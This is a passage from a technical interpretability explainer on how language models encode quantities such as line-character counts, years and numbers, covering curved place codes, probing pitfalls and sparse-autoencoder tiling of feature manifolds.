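| 60 | 144° | −0.81 | −0.06 |
| 75 | 180° | −1.00 | −0.33 |

On the circle, the similarity falls steadily all the way to the opposite side. With three pairs, it falls faster at first, which makes the code more precise, but after reaching about −0.44 it climbs back to just above zero (0.02) before falling again. With other mixtures of frequencies, it rebounds further.

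When there are more vectors than dimensions, no choice of curve can avoid unwanted similarity altogether. The cosine similarities of N unit vectors in k dimensions form an N-by-N matrix with at most k non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to N because every diagonal entry is 1. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least N²/k, so the average squared similarity is at least 1/k. In 150 dimensions, the similarity of each of the 150 vectors with itself already accounts for that minimum, so different vectors can all be at right angles to one another. In six dimensions the minimum is 1/6, and the three pairs reach it exactly.

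Gurnee and colleagues use two toy models to show that this crowding can explain the ripples in the count curve. The first starts with an ideal arrangement of values around a circle, in which each value's unit vector is similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest, which is easy in 150 dimensions. The similarity between two vectors depends only on how far apart their values are on the circle, so the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are sines and cosines. They then project the vectors into five dimensions by keeping only the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This makes the similarities ring, or ripple, as a sharp pulse does when a filter removes its high frequencies.

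Assuming a very narrow ideal peak gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The five largest eigenvalues are then nearly equal, and they belong to the constant and to the sine-cosine pairs at frequencies 1 and 2. Keeping only these five components gives a similarity of (1 + 2cos t + 2cos 2t)/5 at angle t. It falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle, where the ideal value is 0.

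Gurnee and colleagues are referring to this construction when they call rippled curves optimal. Among all similarity matrices that five dimensions allow, the shortened matrix has the smallest sum of squared differences from the ideal one. That result takes the ideal similarities and the number of dimensions as given, and it weights errors equally for every pair of values. It does not measure how well a model predicts line breaks. It also assumes a closed circle with even spacing, whereas the character count has two ends and shows dilation. Even so, the sines and cosines fit the real count curve well. They explain at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much as possible.

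The second toy model produces a similar curve without using eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, again in a closed loop to avoid special behaviour at the ends. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. They chose six to match the error of their probes. The points settle into a rippled curve whose similarities show two rings. Attracting fewer neighbours or adding dimensions increases the curvature and the ringing. In three dimensions the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, a shape that also appears in Modell and colleagues' plots of the vectors for years, colours and dates.

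The minimum of 1/k explains why the simulation has to ring. With 100 points in six dimensions, the squared similarities of a point add up to at least 100/6 = 16.7 on average. The point itself and its 12 attracted neighbours can account for at most 13 of that. The other 87 points must account for the remaining 3.7, so their typical similarity is at least 0.2 in magnitude. The forces only determine which distances are affected, and the simulation sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement. Crowding doesn't always produce a smooth curve. In the 2023 toy model of features around a circle by Olah and Batson at Anthropic, the embedding broke up into discrete units, although they suspected that training had failed at the narrowest tuning width.

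The theory of Karkada and colleagues, which traces the ripples in historical years to word statistics, uses almost the same mathematics. Word vectors keep the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix, and for years these are again waves. A wave of frequency k has amplitude √(2s/(1 + s²k²)), where s measures how slowly the association between two years fades as the time between them grows. This theory does not require any pressure to separate neighbouring years. It is hard to choose between the two explanations for years, but the character count favours the crowding explanation, because the count does not appear explicitly in the model's input or output and so word statistics cannot shape its curve directly.

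The theory also shows that extra dimensions help a linear probe less than they help the comparison of neighbours. For values evenly spaced around a closed loop, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear readout falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components. With m sine-cosine pairs, the readout leaves a fraction (6/π²)·(1/(m + 1)² + 1/(m + 2)² + …) of the variance unexplained, which is 39, 24 and 17 per cent for one, two and three pairs. With three pairs instead of one, neighbours are more than twice as far apart, but the readout's typical error is only a third smaller. Much of that error lies near the point where the loop closes and the value jumps from its maximum to its minimum.

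### The cost in shared space

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each active feature adds a little noise to the others, so this works for features that are rarely active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a frequent feature collides with others on many examples, so the same overlap does more harm.

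In text with a fixed line width, every token has a character count. Gurnee and colleagues describe the six dimensions that represent this count as densely active and therefore less suitable for sharing with other features. They also set these dimensions to zero in an early layer. This substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, as one would expect if few other features depend on these dimensions.

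A magnitude direction for the same quantity would be just as active but would take up only one dimension. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts dimensions in the same way, assigning one to a segment and two to a circle, although one number describes a position on either. Its toy model has 128 such objects in 128 dimensions, half of them segments and half curved. The curved objects need at least two dimensions each, which brings the total to at least 192. The objects therefore have to overlap, which is tolerable because each data point contains only a few of them.

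Comparing one dimension with six is slightly misleading, however, because the two codes differ in precision. To match the 0.090 spacing of the three-pair curve, a line of 150 values would have to be 149 × 0.090 = 13.5 long. Its values would typically lie 13.5/√12 = 3.9 from its centre, compared with 1 for the curve. In a vector with 5,120 entries, the width of Llama 2 13B, a feature with a random direction picks up about 1/√5,120 = 0.014 of any other signal, so it would pick up 0.054 from the line and 0.014 from the curve. The line leaves five more dimensions free but interferes almost four times as much with nearly every feature in the others. Six dimensions are also only about 0.1 per cent of 5,120, so the curve's extra dimensions become a serious drawback only if a model keeps many such quantities at once. For a quantity that needs only coarse distinctions, a short line uses fewer dimensions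 and interferes less.

### Spreading precision over the range

So far the spacing has been even. If small values are much more common than large ones, a network could make fewer mistakes overall by spacing the small values more widely. Neuroscientists call this reasoning efficient coding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applies it to numbers in language models.

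In their derivation, the number n has a position φ(n) between 0 and 1, and the readout adds noise with standard deviation σ. If p(n) is the frequency of n, the number of levels that the readout can distinguish near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ, the slope of the code divided by the noise. The code should maximise

∫ p(n)·log(φ′(n)/σ) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1.

At the optimum, moving a little slope from one number to another brings no gain, so p(n)/φ′(n) must be the same for every n. Since p and φ′ both add up to 1, φ′(n) = p(n). The best position for n is therefore the share of occurrences that are no larger than n. If frequency falls as 1/n, φ(n) grows like log n, which is roughly how some models space written numbers. For the numbers from 1 to 150, the first ten would take up 52 per cent of the line and the last fifty 7 per cent.

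The logarithmic form depends on the measure of success as well as on the frequencies. If the aim is instead to minimise the average squared error in n, ∫ p(n)·σ²/φ′(n)² dn, the same method gives a slope φ′(n) proportional to the cube root of p(n). With frequencies that fall as 1/n, φ(n) then grows like n^(2/3), and the spacing at 10 is 2.2 times the spacing at 100, compared with ten times for the logarithm. A measured logarithmic spacing is therefore evidence for a particular combination of frequencies and objective, but other combinations could produce it too.

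Wu and colleagues also conclude that the best code in this setting is monotone, so a code with a peak would be worse. This holds for a single channel, because a number that rises and then falls gives the same position to two different values. But a place code has several channels, so its curve can turn back in any one dimension while the others keep the values distinct. Assuming a single scalar therefore rules out place codes, and the derivation does not show that magnitude directions are better than them. Wu and colleagues limit the result to an idealised coordinate for a whole population of neurons and note that the models they tested follow it only partly.

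The argument does apply to position along a curve, because a curve also has a limited length to divide among its values. Modell and colleagues show how similarity determines that length. If the cosine similarity of nearby values is a function g of their squared distance in the quantity, the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the range it represents, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. On the three-pair curve, nearby values have a similarity of about 1 − (7/3)t², so the factor is √(14/3) ≈ 2.16, as before. If common values get longer stretches of the curve, features placed evenly along it will respond to narrow ranges of common values and wide ranges of rare ones, which would produce dilation.

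GPT-2 small represents the years from 1900 to 1999 with uneven spacing. Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years between two dates. The model was released in 2019. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 has a length of ln(30/20) = 0.41, and the decade from 1900 to 1910 has a length of only ln(119/109) = 0.09. Efficient coding with the logarithmic objective would predict this if mentions of a year in the training text were inversely proportional to its age. Testing that would require counting the mentions.

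The dilation of the character count also fits efficient coding, since every line passes through the small counts and only long lines reach the large ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the start of the line provides a natural anchor for the features. Errors may also build up along the line. If the model's estimate of each token's length has a small independent error, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and fine spacing at high counts would be wasted. Training a small model only on text with lines of about 80 characters could help decide between frequency and accumulated error. Nearly all counts up to 80 would then be about equally common, so the tuning curves should have equal width if frequency is the only cause, but should still widen toward the end of the line if errors accumulate.

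## Finding out which code a model uses

Suppose that a model places the values 1 to 150 on a corkscrew that makes two full turns at a radius of 1 while it rises by a height of 1:

h(x) = (cos(4πx/150), sin(4πx/150), x/150).

A linear probe with the weights (0, 0, 150) reads x from this vector without error, so its R² is 1. A straight line still describes the points poorly. The best line along which position is proportional to x explains only 15 per cent of their variance, because most of the variance is in the circular part, to which the probe gives zero weight.

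The probe's R² stays high when noise is added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every entry, the height gives x to within about 3 values, and R² is 1 − 3²/43.3² = 0.995. A readout that used the whole curve would typically be off by only about a quarter of a value (0.02/0.084), because neighbouring values are 0.084 apart on the corkscrew. A high R² therefore doesn't show which code the model uses. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real example, with an R² of 0.985.

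A probe can reach a high R² even when the model has not learned the quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two numbers through small networks with random weights. Once the networks had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, because a weighted sum of enough random functions can closely approximate most smooth functions. In a trained image model, probes predicted the positions of objects in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88, but they also reached an R² of up to 0.66 on the same network with random weights. Any probe result therefore needs to be compared with the result from an untrained copy of the model.

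### Preparing the data

To find the code, we measure the shape of the representation. We first need data in which the quantity varies independently of everything else. For example, a count of 42 should occur after many different tokens, in lines of different widths and after different numbers of tokens. This is harder to arrange for written numbers. The numbers 20 to 29 share a first digit, and the number of digits changes at 10, so a model could group numbers for reasons unrelated to size.

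A probe also has to target the right quantity. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes, and later realised they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of position and line width.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes the requirement of independence precise. Let the activation vector be φ(x) + η, where φ(x) depends on the value and η on the rest of the context. The value mean is then

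φ(x) + E[η | x],

where the second term is the average of η over the tokens with value x. If η is independent of x, this term is the same for every value, and the value means trace the code exactly, apart from a constant shift. If it is not, the changing mix of contexts adds a path of its own.

### Variance and similarity

The next step is to average the activations for each value and run a principal component analysis on the averages. The overall mean should be subtracted before computing cosine similarities, since a large constant vector makes all of them close to 1. The table shows the expected results for each code without noise.

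| Check | Magnitude direction | Place code |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the value means | One component | Several components |
| Cosine similarity, overall mean subtracted | 1 on the same side of the mean, −1 across it | A diagonal band, often with ringing |
| Straight line with free spacing | Fits exactly | Leaves a smooth, repeatable remainder |
| Linear readouts of the vector | All monotone or constant | Some have a peak |
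| Replacing the first component only | Changes the value completely | Moves the vector off the curve |

If you don't subtract the overall mean, a magnitude direction gives similarities that fall steadily with the distance between values. In the earlier example with h₀ = (−0.8, 0.6), the similarity of value 1 to values 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 0.95, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.83. The pattern looks like a broad diagonal band, but it has no ringing.

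A curve can also have one dominant component, so finding one does not establish a magnitude direction. In the half circle with five values, the first component accounts for 78 per cent of the variance, and the remaining 22 per cent makes it a curve. One can test whether a small second component is real by computing the value means separately on two halves of the tokens and checking that each value has nearly the same position along that component in both, which would not happen if the component were noise.

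The first component may also follow something other than the value. Engels and colleagues found that for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2, it mostly followed how strongly the feature was active, and the circles appeared in the second and third components. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found a further bend that was not visible in two. Plotting several components is therefore useful, even when two already show a tidy shape.

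### What a straight line leaves over

The direct comparison is to fit h₀ + f(x)·v to the mean activation at each value of x, using half of the tokens, and measure the error on the means from the other half. The function f should be allowed to take any monotone form. Fitting a smooth curve in several dimensions to the means from the first half and testing it on those from the second shows how much of the remaining error comes from assuming that the means lie on a straight line.

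Kutluozen and colleagues use a related measure, which they call reverse predictivity. It predicts the activation vector from the quantity instead of the quantity from the vector:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − a − x·b‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation, and a and b are fitted vectors. The 15 per cent for the corkscrew is a reverse R². In the simulations by Kutluozen and colleagues, three networks had an ordinary R² of about 1, but their reverse R² differed. It was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for an untrained one.

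For a single quantity, reverse R² cannot exceed the first principal component's share of the variance, so the result should be compared with that maximum. When the calculation uses individual tokens, a low score may mean that the quantity accounts for little of what the vector represents, or that the quantity lies on a curve, which Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge also scores low on their measure. Averaging the vectors for each value largely removes the first explanation. The published tests cover only image models, though the calculation is the same for language models.

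Modell's Manifold Probe counts the different functions of a quantity x that a linear readout can predict. It searches the smooth functions of x for the most predictable one, then for the most predictable one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the model represents x with a magnitude direction, every linear readout has the form a·f(x) + b, so once the probe has found f, no function uncorrelated with f should be predictable on held-out data.

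Modell applied this to release years between 1950 and 2020 in Llama 2 7B, using the last token of the names of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was almost the year itself, which is why an ordinary linear probe had worked well. The first five functions, after a rotation that concentrates each on a short period, roughly separate the decades and have held-out R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

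This is relevant to the open question about birth years, because the model also has to recall a release year from a name. It suggests that recalled years take up more than one dimension. However, songs from the 1970s and 1990s differ in genre as well as date. A representation of genre could separate the decades, and would violate the independence that the method assumes. Adding the fitted vectors moved the model's answers towards the chosen years, so the vectors are at least connected to the dates it gives.

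### Tuning curves and the choice of neurons

The result of plotting single neurons' activity against the quantity depends on which neurons one plots, though this seems a more direct way to identify the code. Wu and colleagues gave 17 open models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the sentence "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40 and recorded neurons in the feed-forward layers. In every model, the neuron that best tracked the number had a held-out correlation between 0.68 and 0.98.

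Ranking the neurons by linear correlation returned only monotone ones. A neuron whose activity peaks at 20.5 and falls equally on both sides has zero correlation with the number, however sharply tuned it is. Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic function of n fitted their activity on held-out numbers. They counted a neuron as peaked if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and had its turning point between 5 and 36. Every model had hundreds to thousands of peaked neurons, but their share of the top 30 differed by model family.

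| Family | Models | Peaked neurons in the top 30 | Digit-word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0% and 23% | 0.51 and 0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13% and 27% | 0.68 and 0.59 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17% and 40% | 0.60 and 0.70 |
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |

These percentages are rough because the quadratic criterion can err in both directions. A neuron with activity 1 − e^(−n/8) rises throughout the range, but it counts as peaked because the best quadratic turns near 30 and explains about 23 percentage points more of its variance than a line does. A neuron with a genuine but narrow peak at 20.5, shaped like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3, would rank far below the monotone neurons because the best quadratic explains only 39 per cent of its variance. Checking that activity falls on both sides of the peak would fix the first problem, and fitting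 a more flexible curve than a quadratic would fix the second.

Peaked neurons in these layers also do not prove that the residual stream contains a place code. In these models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two linear readings of the vector, after passing one of them through a smooth threshold. If the readings are proportional to n and 41 − n, their product is proportional to n(41 − n), which peaks at 20.5. A network can therefore build a peaked neuron from a magnitude direction. A single linear readout of a magnitude direction has no peak, so the tuning curves to plot for the residual stream are those of single linear readouts.

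The last column of the table comes from a test of whether peaked neurons respond to the number or to its token. Wu and colleagues presented each number as a digit string ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"), and correlated the two tuning curves of each peaked neuron. The average correlations for the Llama, Phi and Mistral families were 0.59 to 0.70 for peaked neurons and 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons in the same models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96.

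This is moderate evidence that the tuning extends beyond one written form. The random baseline is high, perhaps because the formats share some structure. For example, "twenty-one" to "twenty-nine" share a word, just as 21 to 29 share a digit. The margin over the baseline was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B. A neuron could also pass the test by learning only the two names, such as "17" and "seventeen", for each of a few neighbouring numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter test using stimuli without number symbols, such as a set of items to count.

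### Measuring distance along the curve

If the value means form a curve, the next step is to measure how the model spaces the values along it. Modell and colleagues derived a factor, √(−2g′(0)), that relates the curve's length to distance in the quantity, where g gives the cosine similarity of nearby values as a function of their squared distance. The factor applies to every short step, and so to any stretch of the curve. Path length therefore recovers distances in the quantity up to a choice of unit, even if g is unknown. This assumes that the direction of the vector changes continuously with the value, and that the similarity of nearby values depends only on how far apart they are. The result uses only the similarities of close neighbours, so ringing does not affect it.

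Modell and colleagues estimated distance along the curve by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and taking the shortest route through the links. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the order along the route matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. This correlation can't show that the years are spaced logarithmically, because stretching part of the curve leaves their order unchanged. For days of the year in OpenAI's text embeddings, the ordinary distance between dates fit well, with a correlation of 0.97. A scale chosen after seeing the data will tend to fit well, so the logarithmic scale for years needs confirmation on another model.

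The method can fail badly when the curve passes close to itself. On the earlier curve with frequencies 1 and 10, the vectors for 42 and 57 are 0.44 apart, while those for 42 and 44 are 0.58 apart. Linking each value to its four nearest neighbours therefore connects 42 directly to 57, which shortens the path between them from about 4.4 to 0.44. Modell and colleagues say they often had to remove such links by hand. If the values are known, joining the mean vectors for each value in numerical order avoids the problem.

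A good match between distances does not distinguish the two codes. Modell and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1, which bends even a magnitude direction into an arc. Without rescaling, we can compare the length of the route with the straight distance between its ends. These are equal on a line, but the route is 1.53 times as long on the half circle with five values. Noise also lengthens the route, so the baseline should be a straight line with the same amount of noise.

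### Whether a feature splits into lines

Several components could also mean that the model stores two separate quantities, each along its own line. In 2024, Engels and colleagues developed two tests for this, both for points in a plane. The separability test rotates the plane through 1,000 angles. At each angle, it estimates the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the mutual information is close to zero at some angle, the feature splits into two independent parts. A magnitude direction with unrelated noise beside it splits this way, unlike the half circle.

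The mixture test looks for features that take turns. When one of them is active, the other is constant, so many points lie on a line. The test searches for the narrow strip that contains the largest share of the points:

M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where f is a point in the plane, v and c set the strip's direction and position, and ε = 0.1 sets its width. For an artificial mixture, the strip held 64 per cent of the points, compared with 18 per cent for a shape that does not split.

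Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 on both tests. The groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but combining the scores differently dropped one of them to 105th. The tests are useful for picking out candidates, but a rank proves little by itself. The tests also examine two dimensions at a time, whereas a long curve can need six. Engels and colleagues note that their definitions are purely statistical, so a high score does not show that the model uses the shape.

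### False lines and false curves

A convincing line or curve can result from having too few values. If the mean activations for N values lie in a space of at least N − 1 dimensions, a linear function can usually match any N targets exactly. A probe on the full activation vectors could therefore fit the seven days of the week perfectly to a circle, a line or a random order. An equally good fit with shuffled labels is a warning sign.

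Reducing the number of dimensions, penalising large weights and testing on values that the fit did not include all help guard against overfitting. Holding out tokens is not enough if the same values appear in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues penalised large weights when they read latitude and longitude from the names of only 45 cities. On held-out cities, they obtained R² values of about 0.43 to 0.68, which dropped to near zero when they shuffled the labels. The Manifold Probe needs many more examples than dimensions, and Modell estimates that the largest models could require tens of thousands of examples.

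Averaging over contexts can hide a curve. Suppose half of the contexts use the code (cos t, sin t) and the other half use (cos t, −sin t), with t running from 0 to 180 degrees. The mean for each value is (cos t, 0), so the means form a straight line with one component, although no single context uses that code. The curve is visible in the individual vectors, since those for the middle values lie far from the line.

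Averaging can also create a curve. For example, a model might have a magnitude direction and a second, unrelated direction that is active only in quotations. If quotations make up 0, 50, 100, 50 and 0 per cent of the tokens at the values 1 to 5, the means form an arch. Computing the means separately for each kind of context reveals both errors. For the character count, this would require repeating the analysis at a single line width, because only the widest lines in the data reach counts above 145.

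Logarithmic spacing can make a straight line look curved. If a model places n at log n along one direction, a fit that forces even spacing leaves 16 per cent of the variance unexplained for the numbers 1 to 40. The leftover error is smooth and repeatable, as it would be for a curve. But the value means have only one component, and the error disappears if the fit allows any monotone f. Normalisation is harder to rule out as the source of a curve because it actually bends the line, so the spectrum should be computed from vectors taken before that step.

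### Testing what the model uses

The final step is to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the value mean for the true count of 42 and added the value mean for another count. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, keeping the earlier token's count six characters behind the later one's. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

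The same experiment can distinguish the two codes by varying how many components are replaced. If the model uses a magnitude direction, replacing the first component should have the full effect, and replacing others as well should add nothing. If it uses a place code, replacing only the first component produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any value, and the effect should keep growing until the replaced components cover all the dimensions of the curve. Replacing random subspaces of the same size provides a baseline.

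Engels and colleagues also tested points off the curve. They asked Mistral 7B questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and moved the weekday's representation to a grid of positions in the plane of its circle, with 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. They set the rest of the vector to its average so that other copies of the weekday could not restore the original answer. The answers depended mainly on the angle, which divides the plane into wedges, as a place code should. A magnitude direction would divide it into parallel stripes, one for each answer.

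## What sparse features show about the code

The tuning curves for the character count come from a crosscoder. Training penalises activity in crosscoders and sparse autoencoders alike, so some of what their features look like may come from this penalty. Written feature by feature, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation vector h is

ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with aⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h + bⱼ).

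Here c is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j (with length 1) and aⱼ is its activity, which a weight vector eⱼ and a constant bⱼ determine. A common form of training penalises the sum of the activities instead of the number of active features, and minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(a₁ + a₂ + …).

### One feature for a line

Suppose a model uses a magnitude direction h₀ + f(x)·v, c equals h₀, and f(x) is never negative. A single feature with direction v can then reconstruct every value. The loss is (f(x) − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = f(x) − λ/2, so the activity rises with the value and stays slightly below it. Dividing the range among several features with the same direction would not lower the loss, because their activities would add up to the same total. If f(x) takes both signs, the dictionary needs a second feature with direction −v, since activities cannot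 be negative.

The constant c cannot absorb h₀ if h₀ is present only at tokens where the quantity applies. In the earlier example, h₀ = (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to v. With one feature for h₀ and one for v, the total activity for a value x is 1 + x, which sums to 20 over the values 1 to 5. With five features that each point at one value, the activity is √(1 + x²), which sums to about 16. The penalty therefore favours local features even when the values lie on a straight line.

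A ReLU autoencoder cannot build hill-shaped features from a magnitude direction, because no linear readout of that direction has a peak. A hill-shaped tuning curve in such an autoencoder is therefore evidence that the mean vectors for different values lie on a curve, provided that the rest of the vector is independent of the value. The same holds for JumpReLU autoencoders, which set readings below a threshold to zero and leave the others unchanged. The feature in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69 characters comes from a JumpReLU autoencoder.

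TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activities, so a feature also switches off when others overtake it. Suppose k is 1 and three features have activities 6 − 2x, 2.5 and 2x − 6, where x is the value represented. For whole-number x, the second feature is active only at 2, 3 and 4, so it looks locally tuned even though the values lie on a line.

### Tiling a circle

With c = 0, four features that point right, up, left and down can rebuild every point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle around the origin. In the upper right quarter, the best activities are cos θ − λ/2 and sin θ − λ/2, which leave a squared error of λ²/2 and a penalty of λ(cos θ + sin θ − λ). With λ = 0.1, the error is 0.005 and the penalty averages 0.1 × (4/π − 0.1) = 0.117, for a total of 0.122.

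A feature that points exactly at a given point needs an activity of only 0.95, which leaves an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095. Giving every point its own feature would take an infinite dictionary, but a finite one can come close by tiling the circle with local features. For n evenly spaced features with the best possible activities, the average loss is very nearly

λ·tan(π/n)/(π/n) − λ²/(4cos²(π/n)).

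| Features | Squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0050 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 0.0029 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 0.0025 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| One per point | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

About nine tenths of the reduction in loss comes from the penalty. A ReLU encoder matches these figures with four features but only comes close with more, because the best tuning curves have a corner at the top and its curves are rounded there. A fixed penalty of 0.1 for each active feature would favour tiling more strongly, with the loss falling from 0.173 for four features to 0.106 for 24.

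In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders of different sizes on points from a circle. The larger ones divided the circle into finer tiles and reached a slightly lower loss, which levelled off only after dozens of features. A circle has no natural divisions, so the objective alone produced the tiles.

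### Larger dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues worried that as a dictionary grows, its new features might go to curves it already covers instead of rarer concepts. Their model assumes that each feature serves one concept. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has nᵢ features, the expected loss is the sum of pᵢ·L(nᵢ). One feature is enough for a concept that is either present or absent. For a curved concept, they suppose that the loss keeps falling as n^(−β) as features are added.

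An extra feature for concept i then saves about pᵢ·β·nᵢ^(−β−1). The best allocation makes this saving equal for every concept, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If frequency falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)), the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of features, N, when β exceeds α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most frequent concept was curved, and a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

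Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres with six to eight dimensions. Their estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, is less reliable. They infer it from slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in the frequencies of real features, but they define the slope as −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

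A single scalar quantity is unlikely to take up millions of features. In the table, going from 24 features to infinitely many lowers the loss by only about half a per cent. A longer curve has room for more features, but the benefit of adding them also shrinks quickly. Concepts with many intrinsic dimensions are more likely to take up that many.

Tiling also stopped early when signal strength varied. When Michaud and colleagues drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a ReLU feature has a fixed threshold. A feature that responds within 30 degrees of its direction at strength 1 responds within 64 degrees at strength 2 and not at all at strength 0.5, so narrow tiles work at only one strength. Engels and colleagues found that signal strength varies for weekdays, months and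 years in GPT-2. A character count applies at every token of fixed-width text, so its strength may vary less, which would make it easier to tile.

Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. If many features tiled one curve, neighbouring features would have nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few nearly parallel pairs in published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, all those neighbours were dead (never active). This test would not detect moderate tiling, since 25 features evenly spaced around a circle are 14.4 degrees apart and have a similarity just below 0.97. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the runaway growth does not occur, because crosscoders of three sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

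The shape of the activations seems to affect how much a larger dictionary helps. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found in two models that this shape predicts, layer by layer, how fast the loss falls as the dictionary grows. In six Gemma layers, the loss appeared to approach a floor that also varied with this shape. They attribute the floor to curvature that sparse sums of straight directions cannot capture.

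### Features for years and weekdays in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders divide up curves in a real language model. They use three terms for the possible results:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features, no more than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, rebuilds every point.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
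- In dilution, several overlapping features cover each stretch, and no small group is enough for the whole curve.

Five types of autoencoder were trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, using 500 million tokens of text. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Their dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most kept about 64, 128 or 256 active per token. The test concepts included years, ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours.

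For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues ranked the features by how much of the remaining variance each direction explained. They then rebuilt the activations from only the first n features and measured the share of variance this recovered. Averaged over concepts and autoencoders, the share levelled off only when n was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupied. They conclude from this large excess that the autoencoders dilute these curves. A small excess would be compatible with capture, because activities cannot be negative and a circle around the origin therefore needs at least three features for its two dimensions.

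Dilution depends partly on how many features the researcher allows to be active. Bhalla and colleagues also built artificial data from 48 known shapes, with four present at a time, and varied the number of active features from 3 to 25. High settings led to dilution. Capture worked best at about 4, which is surprisingly low because four shapes occupy about ten dimensions on average. The pattern of which features were active together was clearest at about 8 to 16, closer to the expected number.

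In Llama, the ten most important features for years had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, as tiling predicts. But many were not tuned to a single stretch of years. Most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others that became active every ten years, tracking the last digit. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into one token for the first three digits and another for the last, and the recordings come from the last token. The periodic features may therefore identify the digit in that token and be weak evidence of how the model represents the year.

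For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the value means and recorded which feature was most active at each point. The regions where each feature was most active roughly matched the days, but their shapes depended on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while standard ones divided it with straight boundaries. Feature directions from different autoencoders matched only weakly, but when the comparison used only activations from one concept, the arrangement of its values closely matched across autoencoders.

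### Local features and local units

Boundaries that change with the autoencoder cannot all be boundaries in the model. Given this and the circle experiment, locally tuned features alone do not show that the model computes with local units. The sparsity penalty may produce these features even where the underlying curve is real.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the value means ring, and so do the weight vectors of the 150-output classifier, which Gurnee and colleagues trained without crosscoder features. Neither result depends on a dictionary, so a dictionary's sparsity penalty cannot have caused the ringing, and the packed curve is a property of the model. However, the ringing doesn't show where one unit ends and the next begins.

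Tuned neurons are better evidence of local units than sparse features are, because each neuron applies a threshold inside the model. Wu and colleagues found peaked neurons of this kind for written numbers, although a network can build such neurons from a magnitude direction.

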